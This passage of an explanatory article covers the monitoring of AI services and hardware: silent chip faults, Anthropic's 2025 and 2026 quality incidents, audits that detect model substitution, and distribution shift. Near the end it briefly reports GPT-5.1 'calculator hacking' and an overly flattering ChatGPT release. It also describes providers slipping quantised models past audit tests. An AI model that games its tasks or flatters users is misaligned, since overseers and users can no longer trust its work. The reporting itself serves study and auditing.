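| Share of detected faults that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

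Fleetscanner found more faults, presumably because its tests can be longer and more intrusive. But Ripple found 7% that Fleetscanner could not, because some faults appear only when the processor switches rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work. A long test on an idle machine never creates that situation, however many calculations it includes. Ripple was also about twelve times as fast at finding the faults that both could detect, which matters because a faulty chip keeps corrupting data until somebody finds it.

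These percentages are shares of the faults that at least one of the two methods detected. They exclude faults that both missed, so 93% is not the share of all faulty chips that Fleetscanner finds. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can be used to estimate the missed faults. It gives 93 × 77 / 70, or about 102 faults for every 100 detected, which would mean that the two tools together missed only about two. But the method assumes that the catches are independent, and the two tools' detections aren't. Meta adapted Ripple's tests from the ones it used during maintenance, so a calculation missing from one tool's tests is likely to be missing from the other's too. The paper also warns that the split between the tools varies with the type of defect.

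In a 2025 account of its methods, Meta reports that Fleetscanner now covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and Ripple covers it within days. Meta also describes a third method, Hardware Sentinel, which runs no tests. It collects the errors that real applications raise and looks for processor cores where these errors are unusually frequent. If the same software keeps crashing on one core and runs well everywhere else, the core is probably at fault.

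According to Meta, Hardware Sentinel "outperforms testing-based methods by 41%" across different applications, processor designs and data centres. Real work plausibly triggers faults that tests miss, since it covers far more combinations of data and conditions. But Meta's account doesn't define the measure, which could be the number of faulty chips found or the speed of finding them. It also isn't clear whether the comparison is with one kind of test or with both together. The figure supports using Hardware Sentinel alongside the tests, but not in place of them. Hardware Sentinel needs an application to raise an error, and a chip that turns one valid price into another may never cause one.

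### Chips that pass the tests and fail at work

Companies train language models on graphics processors, or GPUs. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that they had confirmed to be faulty. They report that the industry's usual synthetic tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Sensors did not reveal the faults either, because temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked the same as on healthy chips.

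Tests before the GPUs went into service caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year. Some GPUs gave wrong results only for numbers within a certain range. When the team reran the work that had first revealed the problem, some devices failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Adding heavy monitoring to the calculations made two of the GPUs fail less often, apparently because it changed the timing.

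The team's solution was to test machines with real training work instead of invented calculations. When a training run behaves strangely, their system returns to a saved point and repeats the same steps with the same model and data on two groups of machines. The results should match to the last digit, so any difference points to a faulty device. The company has used this method to deal with 40 incidents. However, the method works only after something has looked wrong, and it needs software that gives exactly the same result each time on healthy hardware.

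In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), also working with ByteDance, report that the standard tests find about 70% of faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues' figure implies less than 40%. Both figures depend on which tests the engineers ran and how they learned about the faulty GPUs those tests missed, so neither is a general rate. For example, a team that finds faults by repeating real work will tend to find the ones that real work triggers.

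Lei and colleagues check the training calculations as they happen. Their system uses quick arithmetic checks to pick out suspicious results, then confirms them when the GPU would otherwise be idle, for instance by repeating the calculation. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. Other methods found only one more incident in those jobs, which is encouraging, but they could have missed some as well.

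The same idea can work for ordinary software. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a system that sets aside some processor cores to validate the results of others. It detected 87% of corruptions with one such core and 96% with four. The researchers had injected these errors themselves, so they knew the total, which nobody knows for a real fleet. But injected errors may be easier or harder to catch than those produced by worn-out chips.

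## What have scheduled tests of AI services caught and missed?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has twice reported that users got worse answers for weeks while its own tests looked normal. The 2025 faults were in the servers that ran the models, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, a program that uses the models to write software. Outside researchers have built their own tests of commercial models. These have caught many changes, but most of the tests can't show whether a change hurt anyone.

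### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's service or Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. According to Anthropic's account, Sam McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three separate faults overlapped in August and early September.

The largest was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation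 sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Scheduled probes would have had trouble detecting this error early on. Suppose the company in the running example has the same error, each of its 200 hourly prompts opens a new conversation, and replies to misrouted requests fail 20% of the time instead of the usual 1%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average failures rise from 2 an hour to 2.3, too small a change to notice. At 16%, they rise to about 8, and the alarm sounds. But if all 200 prompts belong to one long conversation, sticky routing sends nearly all of them to the same kind of server, usually the right one.

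The probe would have caught the error much sooner if it had failed any reply from the wrong group of servers, which would have required each reply to carry a record of the server that produced it. Even at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, at least one of 200 separate conversations would be misrouted in about 80% of hours. The probes would also have had to use Anthropic's own service. On Google's platform, the error affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so 200 prompts an hour would on average have taken over seven weeks to encounter it once, longer than the error lasted.

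Starting on 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers made the models occasionally produce tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August on two Opus models and until 2 September on Sonnet 4. A probe needed to reach the TPU servers often enough to catch the fault, and to apply a simple rule that fails any English reply containing Thai or Chinese script. A judge model that scores replies for helpfulness might well give a high score to a reply with one stray character. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

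The hardest fault to find was in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate and picks from the most likely ones. A shortcut for finding those candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. A workaround added in December 2024 hid the problem until engineers removed it on 26 August, believing they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, because the fault depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after the shortcut, and whether debugging tools were switched on.

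A probe for this fault would have had to run on the live servers among users' requests, because a quiet test machine processes requests in batches of different sizes. It would also have had to run repeatedly. An operator could choose prompts with one clearly best next token, set the model to always take the most likely token, and count how often it takes another. A few such cases would point to the fault but barely change an overall quality score.

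### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed them

Anthropic's evaluations, which are scored test sets, were not sensitive enough to detect a decline in the quality of Claude's answers. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer can contain a wrong token halfway through and still end correctly. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the incident, Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

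Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, which made examples hard to find. The complaints seemed to contradict one another because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. On 9 September, five weeks after the first misrouted requests, Anthropic thanked users in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

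Anthropic promised evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously in production. Running them there should help catch routing errors, which a test can encounter only if it takes the same route as users' requests. For the compiler fault, a test's sensitivity matters more than its schedule, since an insensitive test will keep passing however often it runs. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed an "apparent absence of unit tests" (tests of one small piece of code on its own) and thought that Anthropic was simply relying more heavily on evaluations. A unit test comparing the shortcut's results with the exact calculation, at the batch sizes the live servers use, would probably have exposed the compiler fault more reliably than any conversation with the model.

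### Three product changes in 2026

The next episode began in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes to the product built on top of the models. According to the report, the models and the interface that other programs use to reach them were working normally. Evaluations sent directly to the models would therefore have passed throughout.

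On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. The company's tests had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits for most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A probe could have recorded the same drop if it left the effort at the default, as most users did. But it could not have shown how much quality users were willing to give up for speed.

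### The fault in idle sessions

The change of 26 March caused a fault that was much harder to reproduce. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so at each later step the model has a record of why it made an edit or ran a command. Processing a long history from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the servers keep a processed copy in a cache for the next request and delete it after a period of inactivity. Anthropic's engineers reasoned that if a user came back after more than an hour, the copy would already be gone, and they could save some computation by dropping the old reasoning from the history once, then going back to sending the full history.

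Once a session had been idle for an hour, the program dropped Claude's older reasoning on every later turn, because each request carried an instruction to keep only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The requests also kept missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

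The change had passed human and automated reviews, tests of single functions and of the whole program, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The fault occurred only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One concerned message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed the fault even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

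To catch this, a probe would have had to start a task with several steps, leave the session idle for over an hour, then return and continue for at least two turns. The second turn is essential because the engineers meant to remove the old reasoning on the first. Hourly probes that each start a new conversation never meet these conditions, however many are run. The probe would also have had to run on the public version, with display settings that did not suppress the fault. In terms of the earlier equation, the tests had an error in the mix, because they left out idle sessions, and an error in treatment, because staff used a different version from customers. Correcting only one error could have left the fault hidden.

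The cache would have been easier to check than the quality of the answers. Normally, the second request after a break should reuse the copy that the first one stored, but with the fault, requests kept missing the cache. A program can count these misses exactly, without a judge model or a debate over what makes an answer good. Code review might have taken even less effort. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty change and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

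### One line in a prompt

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The model was to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the change internally for weeks and had found no loss of quality. While looking into the complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

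With enough evaluations, some will show a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models is more convincing. To detect it, a probe set would have needed many tasks that suffer from a word limit. If 200 prompts have a true pass rate of 80%, sampling error alone typically moves the score by about 2.8 points, so a 3-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance.

The three changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. It credits users who sent in specific examples with making the diagnosis possible. The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. (Passing internal tests had not protected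 OpenAI either, when it released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.)

### A test set made only of primes

People outside the companies have run their own repeated tests since 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 scored 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that the model was getting worse.

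The 500 numbers in the original test were all prime. In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded by testing composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", whatever the number. The model's default answer had changed, which looked like a loss of ability because the original test used only primes.

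The size and even the direction of the apparent change depend on the mix of primes and non-primes tested. Suppose each version answers "prime" equally often for primes and non-primes, 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime.

| Numbers in the test set | March score | June score |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |
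| Chosen at random from 1,000 to 20,000 | 13% | 87% |

The same change can look like a collapse, no change or a large improvement, even though neither version has any skill at the task. An operator who uses yes-or-no prompts can guard against this by including some whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no, and counting how often the model gives each answer.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A score of 84% on a balanced set is far better than guessing, so in their tests the March version had some ability that the June version lacked. This partly conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier conclusion that the versions were about equally bad, but the 33-point fall is still much smaller than the 95-point fall first reported.

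The original paper's pass criterion for code had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could have copied the code from between the marks. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the test did not check whether the code was correct.

### Comparing replies without marking them

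Repeating whole benchmarks is also expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheaper approach is to test statistically whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model, without checking whether the replies are correct.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from each of several services that run Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, with replies from Meta's own model files. One test counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. It averages this count separately for pairs of replies from Meta's files, pairs from the service, and pairs with one reply from each.

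Suppose Meta's version answers a prompt with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service answers "yes" 70% of the time. Two replies from Meta's version agree with probability 0.82, two replies from the service agree with probability 0.58, and one reply from each agree with probability 0.66. The measure of difference is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, and it would be 0 if the two versions behaved identically. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

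Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, using an average of ten replies per prompt. When they applied it to 31 services in summer 2024, 11 gave replies that differed from those produced with Meta's files. The cause could be a compressed model, a hidden watermark in the text or extra training, and the replies were not necessarily worse.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a provider could get past such tests. A provider can save money by running a quantised model, which stores its numbers less precisely. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than chance, although the same kind of classifier had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Benchmark scores also hardly differed, with Llama-3-70B scoring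 78.2% on a large multiple-choice test and its quantised version 77.8%. Users may not lose much from a substitution this hard to detect, at least on tasks like these. Comparing replies as Gao and colleagues did detected quantisation in some larger models, but not when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised version.

A low rate of substitution also made Anthropic's routing error hard to detect, because for more than three weeks it affected only about 0.8% of requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for such mixtures. They run the advertised model themselves and calculate how improbable each of the service's replies is under that model. They then subtract the average improbability of the model's own writing and divide by the standard deviation. A score of 3 means the reply is three standard deviations more improbable than the model's average.

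Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. These differences tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, whereas a substitute model makes individual replies stand out. So the method finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the real model under 16 to 19 plausible settings. In one version of the test, more than 7 such replies in 200 set off the alarm.

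For the model Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and replies of ordinary length, the chance of detection was as follows.

| Substitute model | 5% of replies replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A sibling with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| The previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The previous version, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

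The last two rows are for the same substitute model, so the way a platform serves a model can matter as much as which model it is. In the last case, doubling the number of requests didn't help.

The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary services. An audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. Two older statistical tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected none of the 10% substitutions after the team adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings, though they may do better if someone else makes the adjustments. An alarm doesn't prove dishonesty. One service that openly adds its own system prompt triggered it in 99% of audits with ordinary replies. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method can't be used on Claude or other models that their makers keep private.

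### Comparing a service with its own past

Without a reference copy, an outsider can still watch for changes over time. Chauvin and colleagues built a monitor that checks the probabilities returned for a single token every hour. It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 services it tracked. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two didn't answer. There is therefore no confirmation that the alarms were right, and no record of any changes the monitor missed. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach return the probabilities the monitor needs. Anthropic's services did not return them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

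Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always pick its most likely token, and look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. On these prompts, rounding and small variations in the hardware determine which token the model picks, so the reply varies from one request to the next. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the reply then stays the same across requests.

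The researchers find such prompts easily by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They record 50 replies to each as a reference and later compare a few new replies with it, using the total variation distance. If two tokens were equally likely and only one now appears, the distance is 0.5.

In laboratory trials, five prompts with three replies each ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best method that uses only text reached 61% at a similar cost. The researchers also checked 53 live services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches a public record that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different one. In a separate search of 131 low-priced services, they found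 usable prompts on 78%.

These prompts bear almost no resemblance to users' requests, since the researchers chose them only because small changes easily alter the model's reply. They would have missed most of what went wrong at Anthropic. A prompt sent directly to the model doesn't pass through Claude Code, so it could not have revealed the idle-session fault. At its early rate, the routing error would have affected one of the 15 daily replies about once every eight days, and a single odd reply would not have counted as a lasting change.

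## What happens when users change what they ask?

Test requests that imitate users' requests can go out of date if what users ask, or what counts as a right answer, changes between testing and use. This change is called distribution shift.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Users may start to send a new kind of request. If the company's chat assistant becomes able to make pictures, people will ask for them, but none of the 200 test prompts is a request for a picture. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests, such as those to make or analyse images, rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026.

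Users may also keep making the same kinds of request, but in different proportions. The assistant might get mostly homework questions during term and mostly office work in the summer.

The right answer may also change while the request stays the same. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which country has the most people. A test set released in 2023 lists China as the correct answer, but the answer is now India.

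### How quickly the mix changes

Some changes in the mix of requests repeat every day or every week. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal conversations made up about 35% of Claude's chat traffic on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A probe set with a fixed share of each type of request can't match all of these mixes.

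Other changes last. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. ChatGPT showed the opposite trend. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages, while seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The two studies sort requests differently, but an operator still shouldn't assume that its own traffic is changing in the same way as another product's. Users can also take one kind of work to another product. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found coding tasks moving from the Claude.ai chat service to more automated workflows.

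Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 individual Copilot users and found that most of them kept their habits. The mix of requests changed mainly because new users wanted different things. A company that copies its test prompts from long-standing customers could therefore see little change in those customers' requests while its overall traffic becomes less like them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up. This is compatible with stable habits because the figure is a running total, which can't fall. It would double even if people tried each new task once and then went back to their old ones.

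### Reweighting old results

If only the mix of requests has changed, the company can update its estimate without sending new probes. It keeps the results it has and counts some more heavily than others, a method called importance weighting.

Suppose the company has improved its 200 probe prompts, which now consist of 140 short questions, 40 writing tasks and 20 requests about an attached document. After 100 hours it has 20,000 marked replies, 310 (1.55%) of which failed. It then sorts a sample of recent real requests into the same three types and finds that requests about documents are much more common among users than among the probes. For each type c, it divides the users' share p(c) by the probes' share q(c) and multiplies the number of failures of that type by the result.

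| Type | Probe replies | Failures | Probes' share, q | Users' share, p | Weight, p/q | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 14,000 | 70 | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 40 |
| Writing tasks | 4,000 | 40 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 60 |
| Documents | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 30% | 3 | 600 |
| Total | 20,000 | 310 | 100% | 100% | | 700 |

The estimated failure rate for users is 700 in 20,000, or 3.5%. The formula is Σq(c)[p(c)/q(c)]s(c), where p(c) is the share of user requests that are of type c, q(c) is the share of probes of that type, and s(c) is the probes' failure rate for that type. The q(c) terms cancel, leaving Σp(c)s(c), which is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.5%. The assistant is no worse at any type of request than it was before, but users now send more of the requests it handles badly.

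Most of this estimate depends on only 20 of the 200 prompts, because the 20 document prompts supply 600 of the 700 weighted failures. If those 20 happen to be harder than the documents that users send, the weight of 3 triples the resulting error.

### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

For a type with no probes, the weight is undefined because it is p(c) divided by zero. Suppose picture requests, which have no probes, grow to 8% of the traffic and the other three types keep their proportions to one another. If the company leaves pictures out of the calculation, the estimate stays at 3.5%, which assumes that picture requests fail as often as the rest. A probe set can also miss common kinds of requests. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, so a probe set written only in English would miss many requests to a service like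 that.

Reweighting also fails when the right answers change. Suppose the correct answers to 5% of users' short questions have changed, and the assistant still gives the old ones. The company's answer key is also out of date, so the probes keep passing. The reweighted estimate doesn't change, even though the users' failure rate rises from 0.5% to about 5.5% for short questions and from 3.5% to 5.5% overall.

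A test with an outdated answer key can also mark an assistant wrong for giving the current answer. Jiang and colleagues examined five popular sets of factual questions. Among the questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% had an outdated answer by July 2025, depending on the set. Models lost the mark for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of these questions, depending on the model and the set. The program that looked up the current answers was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked, so some of the answers counted as outdated may still be correct. An operator could avoid much of this problem by giving an expiry date to every prompt whose answer can change.

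A fault in the data can look like a change in the users. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried reweighting on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They estimated its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, under three conditions. In the first, they added users who rarely listened to music and were therefore more likely to leave. In the second, they simulated a broken step in the data pipeline that recorded no listening for a random half of the users. The third combined the two.

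| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error with reweighting | Error with a method built for data faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Broken data pipeline | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the users had really changed. When the pipeline broke, reweighting treated keen listeners with missing records as if they had lost interest, and did worse than no correction. When both happened at once, neither method did better than assuming nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues generally get better estimates by reproducing the fault in old data with known outcomes, then reweighting on the features the fault didn't affect. However, the operator has to know which fault occurred.

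The same problem could affect the chat assistant. Suppose a bug drops the file from half of all document requests before the system logs them. The logs now show those requests as short questions, so document requests appear to make up 15% of the traffic instead of 30%, and the reweighted failure rate falls from 3.5% to 2.1%. If every request that lost its file gets a useless reply, the actual failure rate is 17%.

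### How monitors detect a shift

A drift monitor compares recent requests with an older reference sample, such as requests from the month when the company wrote its probes. It usually uses a two-sample test, the kind Gao and colleagues used to compare two sets of replies. The monitor first has to turn each request into numbers. It can record simple features such as length, language and topic, or compute an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

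In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many methods for detecting changes in data and got the best results by running two-sample tests on the output of an already trained classifier instead of on the raw data. They also trained classifiers to tell old data from new. If such a classifier does better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the two samples differ, and the examples it most confidently labels as new help show what has changed.

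*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a monitor used to detect changes in what users ask a language model product with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, it compares structured descriptions of the requests rather than their text. The paper reports that these descriptions carry some information about how satisfied users are, which most drift measures lack.

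False alarms are a constant problem. One popular measure, the population stability index, is Σ[p(c) − q(c)] ln[p(c)/q(c)], where p and q are now the shares in the recent and the reference sample. A change from the probes' mix to the users' mix in the table above would give an index of 0.43. The index is zero when the shares match and can't be negative, so random variation always pushes it up. With ten equally common types and 100 requests in each sample, chance alone gives an index of about 0.18, and with 1,000 requests in each, about 0.02. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran five common detectors continuously on the same data and found that this index often gave false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples.

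Larger samples also make real shifts easier to detect. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found this with two widely available monitoring tools. But larger samples take longer to collect, and the study's measurements exclude that delay. A service with ten requests an hour would need more than four days to collect 1,000.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate averages more than one a day. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, it greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift. No such correction will help a monitor that compares Saturday's requests with Wednesday's, because those requests really do differ. The company would do better to compare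 Saturdays with earlier Saturdays.

### Harmless shifts and invisible harm

Even a correct alarm shows only that the requests have changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a model that makes predictions from tables of data. On one set of income records, the inputs had clearly shifted, but the model's accuracy went up. Any detector that uses only the inputs would raise an alarm in that case.

The same paper defines harmless shifts rather generously, though. With 1,280 test cases, it counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, since a smaller fall could be due to chance. That threshold is statistically sensible, but a shift that raised the chat assistant's failure rate from 1% to 5% would still count as harmless.

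The size of a shift in prompts also doesn't reliably predict how much it harms a model's performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small language models on prompts from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on prompts from another. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access in return for sharing their chats. A judge model compared each reply with one from a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two random samples of WildChat was 0.96.

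| What differed between training and test | Similarity of the prompts | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum grouped users by how early they joined and how much they wrote. Of the three shifts, prompts differed least between these groups, yet the models performed almost as badly across groups as across regions. Performance fell less over time, partly because the study trained both models on some of the same earlier months. These were small models trained on a narrow set of prompts, so a large commercial assistant would probably lose less performance. Still, an operator who ranked the three shifts by prompt similarity alone would have badly underestimated the one between user groups.

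Harm can also occur when the requests stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the drift may be in the model, its tools, its document search or its refusal policy. If the assistant's search index goes out of date, users can ask the same questions as last month and get worse answers. Probes are good at catching this kind of fault because they hold the request constant, provided that some of them need the search index. Probes and drift monitors therefore each catch some faults that the other misses. But if a tax rule changes, neither raises an alarm, because the question about it reads the same and the probe's answer key is out of date.

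An operator can monitor the replies as well, for instance to see whether they are getting shorter or include more refusals. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an operator can detect these changes without knowing the right answers, but that the changes alone don't show that performance is worse.

### Estimating accuracy without marking every reply

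Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly, without anyone checking the replies. The simplest use the model's own confidence. If a spam filter is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident, its average confidence on new emails is an estimate of its accuracy on them. The estimate will be too high if the new emails make the filter confidently wrong.

Another approach is to take several models that do equally well on the old data and count how often they disagree on the new data, since some of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* builds a monitor on this idea, partly because detectors of input shift raise so many alarms about harmless changes. It proves that the monitor detects deterioration, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. Counting disagreements misses errors that all the models share,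 such as an outdated fact they all learned.

Having people check a small sample of replies makes the estimate much more reliable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model to mark many cases, then corrects for the model's bias with a small number of true answers. Suppose a judge model marks 10,000 of the assistant's replies to users and fails 3% of them. People then mark a random 500 of those replies and fail 25 (5%), while the judge failed 16 (3.2%). The judge's failure rate on this sample is 1.8 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 replies is 3% + 1.8% = 4.8%.

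The people's marks alone would have given an estimate of 5%, with a standard error of about 1 point. If 14 of the 16 replies the judge marked as failures were among the 25 that people marked as failures, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points. This gain is modest, and a better judge would increase it. More importantly, people can mark replies against the answers that are right today. Comparing inputs cannot do this. People have to check new replies in every period, because the judge's bias may change along with the requests.

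### What conversations from 2023 can predict about 2026

To measure how well old public conversations can replace current private ones, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI repeated their deployment simulation with WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. The researchers then compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies with its rate on ChatGPT after the model's release.

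The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. If a fault occurs 50 times in 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about 20 or 122, and an error of 1.75 means about 29 or 88. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The old conversations therefore contain real information, but an operator who used them to choose between two versions would be wrong more than a third of the time.

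Old requests can reveal new faults because the current model answers them. In a follow-up with five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat requests brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. The behaviour was new, and GPT-5.1 was released more than a year after the last WildChat conversation in the test. Across all models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is impressive for rates that span four orders of magnitude, but far too imprecise for an operator who needs to tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

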